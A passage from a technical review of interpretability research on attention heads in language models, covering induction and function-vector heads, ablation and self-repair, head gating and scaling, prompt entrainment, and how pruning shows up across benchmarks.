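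They then repeated the test after removing the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads from the list of induction heads, and the top 2 per cent of induction heads from the list of function-vector heads. They disabled 1 to 20 per cent of all heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and gave the models ten examples of each of 19 tasks. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, disabling either kind had about the same effect.

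The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads because their score measures how much a head helps on prompts with ten examples, while the induction score measures only where a head attends in a random sequence. Yin and Steinhardt chose and tested heads on different tasks, but in the same format, so the function-vector score should be better at predicting few-shot effects. It is more surprising that induction heads did no better than random ones, and the uneven selection doesn't explain that.

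Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had first been strong induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, before the function-vector heads did.

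Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that function-vector heads may keep doing both jobs, and that their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. Disabling function-vector heads without high induction scores still did considerable harm, which counts against this second explanation. A more direct test of the stepping-stone idea would be to prevent induction heads from forming and then check whether function-vector heads appear.

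### Few-shot answers and token loss give different rankings

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026) repeats the exclusive ablations in newly trained models of three designs. The dense models have separate weights for every layer. The grown models start with four layers and repeatedly duplicate a block of four, and the copies then train independently. The looped models apply one block of layers twice. The sizes are 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters, counted for the dense version.

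The study again measured few-shot performance on 19 tasks with ten examples each, now using F1. It calculated the token-loss score on 10,000 educational web documents. In all three 3-billion-parameter models, disabling function-vector heads lowered F1 more than disabling induction heads did, but lowered the token-loss score less. Yin and Steinhardt had found the same pattern in models with more than about 345 million parameters.

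The loss at each position helps explain why removing function-vector heads can do more harm than removing induction heads but affect the score less. With 9 per cent of heads disabled, removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then stayed roughly level. The increase from removing induction heads grew with position. Suppose removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads adds 0.05 and 0.20. Removing function-vector heads does more harm at both positions, but if the score is the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, the two increases cancel and the score doesn't change. Removing induction heads lowers it by 0.15 nats.

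In the dense 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads for predicting late tokens, although induction heads appeared more important by the token-loss score. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads late in the text.

Disabling many induction heads also harmed the grown and looped models more than the dense one, on both F1 and the token-loss score. For the grown model, duplication during training may be part of the reason. Its 12 strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the 12 come from two of those. If the copies still do similar work, disabling a few leaves others in place, and the damage appears only once most are disabled.

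These differences between designs are less certain than the one between the two measures, because each model was trained only once. The looped model also has fewer weights, about 2.45 billion. The experiment counts each use of a shared head separately, so a head disabled in the first pass through the block may still work in the second.

### Five induction heads or a whole network of them

Even for plain copying, disabling the clearest induction heads may not be enough. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for the heads that work with them, using only the model's weights. For each pair of components, let $W$ be the matrix with which the earlier one writes to the residual stream and $R$ the matrix with which the later one reads from it. Their coupling is

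$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is near 0 if the later component ignores the directions in which the earlier one writes, and it can be at most 1. Wang linked pairs of heads whose coupling was unusually strong for their type and distance, and a clustering algorithm divided the linked heads into groups. In GPT-2 small, one group of 30 contained all five of the clearest induction heads. The same map ranked a known previous-token head as the strongest writer into the keys of every one of them.

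Wang tested copying with a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The table gives the percentage of this gain that was lost when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages. Each control contains as many heads as the whole group.

| Model and parameters | Heads in the group | Five clearest induction heads | Whole group | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads from outside the group |
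|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 124M | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium, 345M | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large, 774M | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo, 125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia, 160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The percentages for the five heads understate the damage, because the gain is measured in log-probability and random tokens start with a very high loss. In GPT-2 small, disabling the five heads removed 60.8 per cent of the gain, but reliable copying practically stopped. The loss on the repeated block rose from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, which means the geometric mean probability of the right token fell from about 81 to 0.05 per cent. In GPT-2 medium, the loss rose only from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, but the probability still fell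 from about 82 to 54 per cent.

The five heads also make up a smaller share of all heads in larger models, falling from 3.5 per cent in GPT-2 small to 0.7 per cent in GPT-2 large. That may be one reason the larger GPT-2 models lose so little. Size alone doesn't predict the loss, though, since Pythia-2.8B, the largest model in the table, lost 41.3 per cent.

In GPT-2 small, Wang also disabled parts of the group separately. Without the previous-token head, the model lost 1.9 per cent of the gain. Without the 24 other heads outside the five, it lost 13.5 per cent, which is within the range for random heads. Disabling these 25 heads together removed 72.9 per cent of the gain. Either part can evidently make up for much of the loss of the other.

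Wang concludes that the rest of the group contains redundant components for induction, but these 25 heads may not all be able to copy. Some probably just supply the record of preceding tokens that the five induction heads rely on. GPT-2 medium is better evidence for duplicate copying, because most of its copying remained without the five clearest heads.

### The control problem in Pythia-2.8B

In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 43 per cent of the model's heads, and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. Those layers don't have enough other heads to match the group layer by layer, so Wang had to take 222 of the 443 heads in the layer-matched control from the group itself. Disabling the control heads destroyed 90.5 per cent of the gain, almost as much as disabling the whole group did. But because the control contains half of the group, this result can't show whether the group is special.

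The other control disabled 443 heads from outside the group and destroyed only 2.9 per cent. Pythia-2.8B can still copy after losing that many heads, which is good evidence that the heads needed for copying are mostly inside the group. But the control heads are distributed differently across the layers, which could explain part of the difference. Neither control shows how many heads in the group are involved in induction. A fairer test would compare smaller parts of the group with other heads, in layers that have enough of both.

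Two other results in the table are hard to interpret. In GPT-Neo, disabling random heads did nearly as much damage as disabling the group, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 large, disabling the group raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model lost far more than its ability to copy. Even in GPT-2 small, disabling the group raised that loss by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 when only the five induction heads were disabled.

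### Sorting heads with adjustable gates

Ranking heads by one score at a time can miss heads that matter only in combination. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead adjust all heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 and 1, leave the model's weights unchanged, and choose the gates that minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

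The first term is the loss on the correct answers $y$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the logistic function, cut off at extreme values, so the term rises with the gate. After an initial fit with $\lambda = 0$, they fit the gates once with a positive $\lambda$ to push them towards 1 and once with a negative $\lambda$ to push them towards 0.

A facilitating head's gate stays high both times, because closing it would make the answers worse. An interfering head's gate stays low both times. If the gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed, the head is irrelevant to the task.

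Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On questions about grammar and common sense, roughly a quarter of the heads were facilitating and nearly two thirds were irrelevant. On mathematics problems with worked solutions, 53 per cent were facilitating and 39 per cent were irrelevant.

Repeating the fit with a different random seed often changed these labels, and hardly any heads were interfering in every run. In Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5 per cent of heads were facilitating for grammar in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.4 per cent in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0 and 25.3 per cent. Several sets of heads can apparently support the same task, and a head that is irrelevant in one set may be necessary in another.

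The method's results also agree reasonably well with those of the search for function-vector heads. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads with high function-vector scores were much more likely than others to be facilitating in at least one run.

### Following instructions without learning from examples

Nam and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needs different heads depending on how the prompt specifies a task. One version of each prompt contained ten examples, and the other contained an instruction and a single example. The six tasks included finding opposites, translating from English to French and forming plurals.

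They then looked for gates that preserve performance on one format while destroying it on the other, by minimising the loss on the first minus the loss on the second. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth. When the gates were fitted to remove learning from examples, accuracy on the ten-example version of the new task fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions usually stayed well above zero and was often close to the original. Gates fitted to remove performance with instructions generally did so on the new task while preserving accuracy with examples.

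The model's abilities to use examples and to follow instructions separate only partly, as the task of forming plurals shows. When Nam and colleagues disabled heads to remove the ability to follow instructions but keep the ability to use examples, accuracy with instructions fell from 98 to 0 per cent, while accuracy with examples fell only from 98 to 92. In the reverse test, accuracy with examples fell from 98 to 0 per cent, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98 to 21. Across the six tasks, performance with instructions held up on three when it was meant to be kept, and performance with examples held up on four. The two formats therefore seem to share some heads, perhaps those that produce the answer once the model has identified the task.

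The fitting procedure makes a complete collapse easier to obtain than ordinary ablation does, because it rewards any combination of gates that makes the ten-example answers wrong, including one that stops the model from reading a long list of word pairs at all. The transfer to a new task rules out damage specific to the five fitted tasks, but the gates may still have damaged the model's ability to read the prompt format. One check would be to give the gated model the same ten pairs and ask it to repeat the third. If it could do that but not infer the task, the case that the gates had removed learning from examples would be stronger.

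## Do other heads take over, and can removal help?

When Wang disabled the five clearest induction heads in GPT-2 medium, most of the gain from repetition remained. Other heads may have been doing the same work all along. Later parts of the model may also have offset some of the loss by changing what they did once the heads were disabled. This is called self-repair, and it can make an ablation understate what a head contributes to the intact model.

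### Direct effect and self-repair

To measure self-repair, one has to know how large the loss would have been without it. Part of every logit comes straight from the head's own output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this part the head's direct effect. For the correct next token $y$, it is

$$DE_h = \frac{u_y \cdot h}{S}$$

where $h$ is the head's output at the current position and $u_y$ is again the final matrix's row for $y$. $S$ is a number proportional to the length of the residual vector. The model divides the vector by $S$ just before the final matrix, in a step called layer normalisation.

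If nothing else in the model reacted to an ablation, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect does. Self-repair is the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE_h$$

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and the experimenter replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which adds nothing. The direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for three fifths of the loss. Someone who looked only at the drop in the logit would estimate the head's contribution as 0.2 instead of 0.5.

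The result can also be negative for a helpful head if later parts relied on its output and do worse without it. The formula gives only the sum of all later changes, so a value near zero may mean that later parts did not change, or that compensation in some offset losses in others.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *The Hydra Effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. They removed whole attention layers, not single heads, from a 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, so the experiment tests stored knowledge rather than context use. For each prompt, they replaced a layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

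In one example, removing the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more to the logit. The other attention blocks hardly changed, but many late MLP blocks lowered the top token's logit less than they do in the intact model. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

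Attention blocks supplied a large part of the compensation when an early layer was removed, but MLP blocks supplied almost all of it when layer 23 of 32 was removed. The direct effect of layer 23 explained 92 per cent of the variance in the compensation for its removal.

Earlier work on GPT-2 small attributed self-repair to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't required. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor models with backups, but they call this conjecture.

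### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with single heads and ordinary text. They tested Pythia and GPT-2 models, as well as Llama-7B, on text from The Pile, the Pythia models' training data. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest. In all the model families, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete, so removing a head usually still lowered the correct logit a little.

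Self-repair varies widely from token to token. Two heads in Pythia-410M showed clear self-repair on average, but on individual tokens it ranged from almost none to more than the head's entire direct effect, in which case removing the head raised the correct logit. For another head in the same model, which had sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much the correct logit fell when the head was removed. No fixed correction can therefore recover a head's direct effect from the measured drop in the logit.

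Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to searches for important heads. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still rank at the top even if self-repair hides half of their effect. The risk of missing a head is greater for borderline heads, and self-repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts. A sweep that disables one head at a time, like the one Sok and colleagues ran on MMLU, could then make a head look dispensable even though the intact model uses it on every question.

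### Repair without a backup

Some self-repair happens where no later head or MLP could supply it. Pythia models run the attention and MLP blocks of a layer side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Removing such a head still often costs less than its direct effect. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, the logit changes by

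$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_h$$

When a head promotes the right token, other components usually promote it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual vector. Removing that output shortens the vector, so the model divides it by a smaller number when normalizing, which enlarges every logit.

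If the correct token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.31, and self-repair is 0.19. But the normalisation also enlarges the logits of wrong tokens. A competitor that the head had no effect on rises from 8 to 8.16. The correct token's lead falls from 2 to 1.53, a drop of 0.47, which is nearly the full 0.5 that the head contributed. This kind of self-repair looks substantial in a single logit but does little to preserve the correct token's lead over a close competitor.

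The replacement value also affects how often the normalisation factor shrinks. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, resampling shrank the factor on 91 per cent of the tokens with the highest direct effects, mean ablation on 99 per cent and zeroing on all. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zeroing, or suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during the ablation. They estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They regard this figure as rough, and it depends on limiting each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent.

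In a second mechanism, anti-erasure, a later neuron that was cancelling part of a head's effect stops doing so when the head is removed, so again nothing takes over the head's role. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP block made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. Which neuron responds varies with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. The GPT-2 small head described in *Copy Suppression* behaves similarly. It lowers the probability of words already in the text, and does so less when the heads that promote those words are removed.

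True takeovers also occur. In the GPT-2 small task about Mary and John, some heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and "backup" heads in later layers start copying it when an experimenter removes the first group. Rushing and Nanda explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error left in the prediction held in the residual stream. A later head that could supply the name therefore does nothing if an earlier one already has. As support, they report that the backup heads copy names on other texts even without ablation, and that they also start copying when they receive the residual vector that the first group normally reads. They also report that one head in GPT-2 medium writes less of the correct answer when the experimenter adds the head's own output, scaled up three times, to its input.

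The hypothesis does not fit every head. Rushing and Nanda note, though only from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. If so, self-repair protects the last step, naming the answer, better than the earlier steps of finding it in the text. Lin and colleagues' results agree only partly. When they masked retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, other heads began to copy, but not enough for the model to still answer correctly.

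### Recovery from corrupted prompts

A model can also recover when the damage is in its prompt. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a September 2026 study, tested this with five instruction-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. It deleted, replaced or misspelled words in the prompt, or inserted irrelevant sentences. One science question was which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands. With half of it replaced, the question begins "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them". The answer options, including the correct one, "dry palms", stay intact, so a model can sometimes choose well from what is left and stored knowledge.

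To find where the recovery happens, the study ran the corrupted prompt and inserted vectors from the clean run at selected positions. In early layers, the answer's logit changed mainly when the vectors were inserted at the corrupted words. In later layers, it changed mainly when they were inserted at uncorrupted positions, and in a small model trained for the purpose, the last position had by far the largest effect. Information had evidently moved between positions by the later layers.

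The study disabled heads only in that small model, which has ten layers of eight heads, 4 million parameters and no MLPs. The model learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. At test time, the experiment replaced some of the numbers with zeros and forced uniform attention on four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the ten layers.

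| Numbers corrupted | No heads disabled | 4 heads | 6 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 95.3 |
| 30% | 67.0 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The study concludes that recovery draws on the accumulated residual stream and not on any single specialised head. The table supports this for light corruption, where disabling an indispensable layer would have lowered the average by about 9.5 points. The support is weaker with half of the numbers corrupted, because disabling such a layer would lower the average by only 2.3 points, and two of the three averages fell by more than that. The published standard deviations don't resolve this, because they match the spread of single right-or-wrong answers and don't show how much the layers differ.

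The recovery must still depend on heads collectively, because only heads can move information between positions. Disabling one layer leaves nine others working, and uniform attention still passes on an average of the sequence. Disabling heads in several layers at once would test whether different layers duplicate the same function, and the five larger models would need their own ablation.

### Heads whose removal raises a score

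Removing a head sometimes raises a model's score, as it did for a few heads in Michel and colleagues' translation model. In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) found much larger gains on long texts. They removed LongChat-7B's heads one at a time and tested the model on line retrieval, which requires finding the number that belongs to a named line among hundreds of similar lines. Accuracy rose or fell by 20 points or more, depending on the head.

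The intact model had plenty of room for such gains. It found 98 per cent of the numbers in texts of 9,000 tokens but only 32 per cent in texts of 31,000, although its designers built it for 32,000. Some of the spread in scores must be due to chance. The published scores move in steps of 2 points, which suggests 50 questions per length, so a 20-point gain would mean ten more correct answers. Lee and colleagues were also looking at the extremes of about a thousand heads. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the spread, though, because they report that the same heads tended to help or harm at both medium and long lengths.

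Heads whose removal helps can instead be weakened. Multiplying the outputs of all such heads by 0.9 raised accuracy at 31,000 tokens from 32 to 56 per cent. Doing the same to the heads whose removal had hurt accuracy lowered it considerably. Weakening the first group while multiplying the outputs of the second by 1.1 worked better than weakening the first group alone. Since such a small change produced a large gain, the "harmful" heads may be only slightly too strong for texts of this length, rather than useless.

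A single head can contain both helpful and harmful parts. The head whose removal helped most is in the model's second layer and has 128 output channels. Zeroing one of these channels raised accuracy by 12 points, most of the gain from removing the whole head, but zeroing some of the others lowered accuracy.

Instead of searching, SEAL trains a multiplier for every head, or for every channel in a finer version, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It trains on 50 made-up examples that have the test's format but random content. The per-head version has 1,024 multipliers in LongChat-7B, and training takes about 40 minutes on one GPU. The multipliers can then be merged into the existing weights, so the model runs as fast as before. The table shows the model's line retrieval accuracy in per cent.

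| Length in tokens | Original | One multiplier per head | One multiplier per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| 19,000 | 84 | 98 | 94 |
| 23,000 | 54 | 100 | 92 |
| 31,000 | 32 | 80 | 88 |

In one example, the correct number was 24819 and the original model answered 24856. Where the two numbers first differ, several heads had raised the logit of the wrong digit, 5, though the right digit, 1, also had a high logit. The multipliers changed the highest-scoring digit from 5 to 1. In this case at least, the original model had found the right line, but competing contributions to the logits kept the correct number out of its answer.

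A LoRA trained for the same task reached 80 per cent at the greatest length, the same as one multiplier per head, so the gain doesn't show that heads are a uniquely good place to intervene. The LoRA did need about 4,000 times as many parameters. The improvement also depends partly on the task. On RULER, multipliers trained to find the most common words in a list also helped with a similar word-counting task, but not much with tracking the values of variables. LongChat's MMLU score barely changed, from 42.5 to 42.3 with per-head multipliers and 42.2 with per-channel multipliers, so the training did no visible harm to performance on short multiple-choice questions.

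The unstable labels from Nam and colleagues' gates suggest that whether a head counts as harmful may also depend on which other heads are active.

### Heads that favour any word in the prompt

Llama-3.1-8B completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe". Putting the word "Asia" before the sentence sharply raises the probability of "Asia". Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. The model raises the logit of any word that has appeared in the prompt, even a random, irrelevant one. The researchers found this effect in GPT-2 XL and in four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. Distracting words usually start with a very low probability, and a mention in the prompt can multiply it by 10 to 100.

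Unlike induction, entrainment needs no repeated sequence. It promotes "Asia" wherever the word appeared in the prompt. Meaning still affects its strength, since false statements, such as one that puts Japan in Africa, had a larger effect than true ones in all five models.

Niu and colleagues searched for the responsible heads in Llama-3.1-8B by giving each head a switch and using gradient descent to learn which switches to turn off. They minimised the logit of the distracting word minus the logit of the correct one, with a penalty to keep the number of disabled heads small. They did this separately for 15 kinds of fact, such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colours, and tested the result on held-out facts. The sets contained between 30 and 110 of the model's 1,024 heads.

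For capitals, the set has 36 heads. The table shows average logits on the held-back questions, with and without a distracting statement about another country's capital.

| | Intact, no statement | Intact, with statement | Heads zeroed, no statement | Heads zeroed, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |

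The statement raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24 in the intact model, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads zeroed. The correct answer's lead under distraction grew from 7.69 to 13.20, and about nine tenths of this growth came from the lower logit of the distracting word. Little of it came from promoting the correct answer, although the training objective could also have favoured heads whose removal does that. A statement about another capital also provides helpful context by indicating what kind of answer to give, and it still raised the correct answer's logit after the ablation.

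On these questions, however, there were no wrong answers for the removal to correct. The right capital ranked first on average both before and after. The distracting word fell from an average rank of about 38 to about 1,290, so the model became harder to distract but no more accurate. Other kinds of fact left more room for improvement. For the inside colour of fruits, the ablation raised the correct answer's lead under distraction from 0.97 to 11.16.

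Niu and colleagues checked for side effects by zeroing the 36 heads for capitals and running other tasks, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three tokens. Arithmetic stayed at 100 per cent. With two examples in the prompt, spelling correction fell from 94.6 to 91.6 per cent and translation from 94.0 to 93.0. Both tasks require the model to read a word in the prompt, so the heads are not necessary for context use in general. The results for the other 14 kinds of fact are harder to trust because the altered model's published top-three score is identical to its top-ten score for each kind, which is unlikely and may be an error in the table.

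A stricter check would use questions whose answer appears only in the prompt. The favoured word is then the correct one, so removing a preference for words in the prompt could make the model answer wrongly. Niu and colleagues left out the standard tests of answering from retrieved documents because those tests are difficult to control.

### Stored knowledge against the prompt

The conflict is sharpest when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. Niu and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jin et al. (separate from the 2026 work on chains of variables) that divided heads into memory heads, which support the answer the model has stored, and context heads, which support the answer in the prompt. Niu and colleagues doubt that these labels hold for a whole model, because their own method found different heads for different kinds of fact.

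In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) re-examined three earlier studies of the competition between repeating a false statement from the prompt and recalling the true fact. One of their prompts reads "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can repeat "Indonesian" or recall "English". They used 10,000 such prompts for GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and another 10,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Each prompt is about a fact that the model gets right when the prompt contains no false statement.

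Two of the three earlier studies changed the strength of particular heads. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick weakened a head in Pythia-1.4B that supported the stored answer, and the model then more often gave the capital city named in the prompt. Ortu et al. instead strengthened a few heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B by multiplying their attention to the false word by a factor $\alpha$, which raised the share of true answers to about half.

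More attention to a false word produces more true answers because the OV circuits of these heads lower the logit of the word they attend to. The third study, *Copy Suppression*, described this behaviour in one of the GPT-2 heads that Ortu et al. used.

Campregher and colleagues reproduced most of the results from Ortu et al. The best boosting factor for GPT-2 was 10 instead of 5, but both gave similar shares of true answers. Factors above 10 made the model unstable, and it increasingly gave answers that were neither the true word nor the false one. Boosting random heads did not produce the same pattern. When "Repeat" or "This is true" replaced "Redefine", the important GPT-2 heads still supported the same answer, though not equally strongly. Boosting them also still helped when the two sentences had different structures.

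These heads suppress copying in general, not just the copying of false words, as Ortu et al. had suggested when they called them factual recall heads. Campregher and colleagues also gave the models prompts that contained true statements, and the heads suppressed the true word too. In the original experiments, the word in the prompt was always false, so suppressing it looked like a preference for the truth. There was an earlier hint of this when Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened such heads in Pythia-1.4B and the share of true answers never exceeded 20 per cent.

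The effect of these heads also varied with the subject of the question, and it varied more in the larger model. A gain on questions about capital cities may therefore not carry over to questions about languages or professions. Similarly, the entrainment heads for capitals differ from those for fruit.

Shifting answers from the prompt to the model's memory improves accuracy only when the memory is right and the prompt is wrong. If an intervention shifts 30 of every 100 answers this way, accuracy could rise by 30 points on prompts with false statements and fall by 30 points on prompts that correct an outdated fact. A fair evaluation would have to include both kinds of prompt in the proportions expected in use.

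## Which tests would show the damage, and which would miss it?

*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports results for Wanda-sp, an older pruning method that ranks attention heads by the size of their weights and of their usual inputs. Removing a seventh of Gemma-2-9B's heads this way slightly raised its average on six multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, from 69.1 to 69.5 per cent, and left its MMLU score at 70.6. But the share of GSM8K problems it solved fell from 68.3 per cent to zero.

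They attribute this to the length of the answers. On TriviaQA, where an intact model usually finishes within 16 tokens, the pruned Gemma's score fell only from 71.5 to 60.3 per cent. A GSM8K solution can take 256 tokens. A score of exactly zero may also mean that the answers were no longer in the format the scoring program requires.

Liu and Liu's method shows the same blind spot with the set of heads held fixed. It deletes the queries and keys in a model's highest layers, so each token there receives only its own value vector. Attention normally averages many value vectors that point in different directions, so the result is shorter than a typical value vector. Without the averaging, the output is too large, so the method multiplies it by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, chosen for each layer to give the lowest perplexity. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B with a quarter of its heads removed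 this way. The written tests are TriviaQA, Natural Questions, GSM8K, MATH-hard and BBH, and all figures are average percentages.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Six tests with fixed options | Five tests with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.6 | 43.1 |
| Pruned, with the chosen α | 64.0 | 31.1 |
| Pruned, with α = 1 | 60.4 | 3.4 |

The two pruned versions score less than four points apart on multiple-choice tests, but one of them can hardly produce a correct answer when it has to write its own.

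Differences between the questions could explain part of that contrast. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) avoids this problem by testing pruned models on the same multilingual questions with and without a list of candidate answers. Many answers that the original model could write became "recognition-only", meaning that the pruned model still picked them from the list but no longer produced them when asked directly. The study is about pruning as a way to compress models, so it doesn't show that missing attention heads cause the gap.

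### Long texts in pruned models

If heads matter mainly for finding things in a long text, pruning them should hurt scores on long texts more than scores on short ones. Liu and Liu tested two pruned models on the 16 English and code tasks in LongBench. The table gives the average scores before and after their method removed a quarter of the heads.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
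| Short tests with fixed options | 65.6 → 64.0 | 65.7 → 64.6 |
| Short tests with written answers | 43.1 → 31.1 | 39.1 → 32.0 |
| LongBench, all 16 tasks | 32.1 → 21.8 | 30.9 → 25.5 |
| LongBench, six document-question tasks | 16.5 → 12.4 | 12.8 → 11.8 |

Long-text scores fell far more than scores on tests with fixed answer options, even after allowing for the 37.5 per cent that guessing would score on those tests. But they fell about as much as scores on short prompts with written answers. Llama's LongBench average fell by 32 per cent and its short written average by 28 per cent, while Mistral's fell by 17 and 18 per cent. In both models, the losses on the six document-question tasks were smaller than those on the short written tests. The size of the loss in these two models therefore depended mostly on whether the model had to write the answer.

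More than half of Llama's net loss on LongBench came from two code completion tasks, where its scores fell from 68.7 to 14.5 and from 62.2 to 25.2. The right next line of code often depends on the lines just above it, so these drops are weak evidence of trouble with long texts. The score for identifying which paragraph a summary describes, a fairly direct test of finding a passage, fell only from 19.5 to 18.4. But that score was already low, and the method removes heads in the top quarter of the layers, while the query-focused and parent-reading heads are mostly in the middle layers.

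Sok and colleagues got similarly mixed results when they removed heads with high sink scores at a pruning ratio of one eighth. Gemma-3-4B lost 38 per cent of its score on Qasper, the questions about scientific papers, while Llama-3.1-8B lost nothing. But the intact models scored only 10 to 13 per cent on Qasper, so these results are as hard to interpret as those on HotpotQA.

A clear answer would need the same questions tested at several prompt lengths. One could start with only the relevant paragraph in the prompt, then add 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of irrelevant text, and check whether the gap between the intact and pruned models' scores widens. The intact model needs testing at every length because length alone can lower its scores. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that five models' scores on mathematics, question answering and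 coding fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly.

The same study improved results by having the model recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem. This step could also help separate failures to find the text from other failures. If a model with disabled heads recites the right sentence but still answers wrongly, it can probably still find the text and has lost something else.

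### A test for each kind of loss

The losses described so far need different tests, and each has tests that are likely to miss it.

| What the model may lose | Test that exposes it | Expected sign | Test likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from the text | A random code hidden among similar codes in a long text | Part of the code is missing, or the answer is a different code | MMLU, or a needle the model could guess |
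| Inference from the text | NoLiMa, MuSiQue or BABILong | A wrong name or place, although the prompt settles the answer | A literal needle test, which may fall less |
| Matching an answer to its letter | The same questions scored by letter and by the text of the options | The letter score falls to guessing and the text score holds | HellaSwag and other tests that score only the text |
| Learning from examples | Ten examples of a task, without an instruction | Accuracy falls with examples but holds with an instruction | The same task with an instruction, or the difference between early and late token loss |
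| Control: stored facts | Short questions with no supporting text | No change; a fall points to wider damage | Lettered questions, which also require matching |
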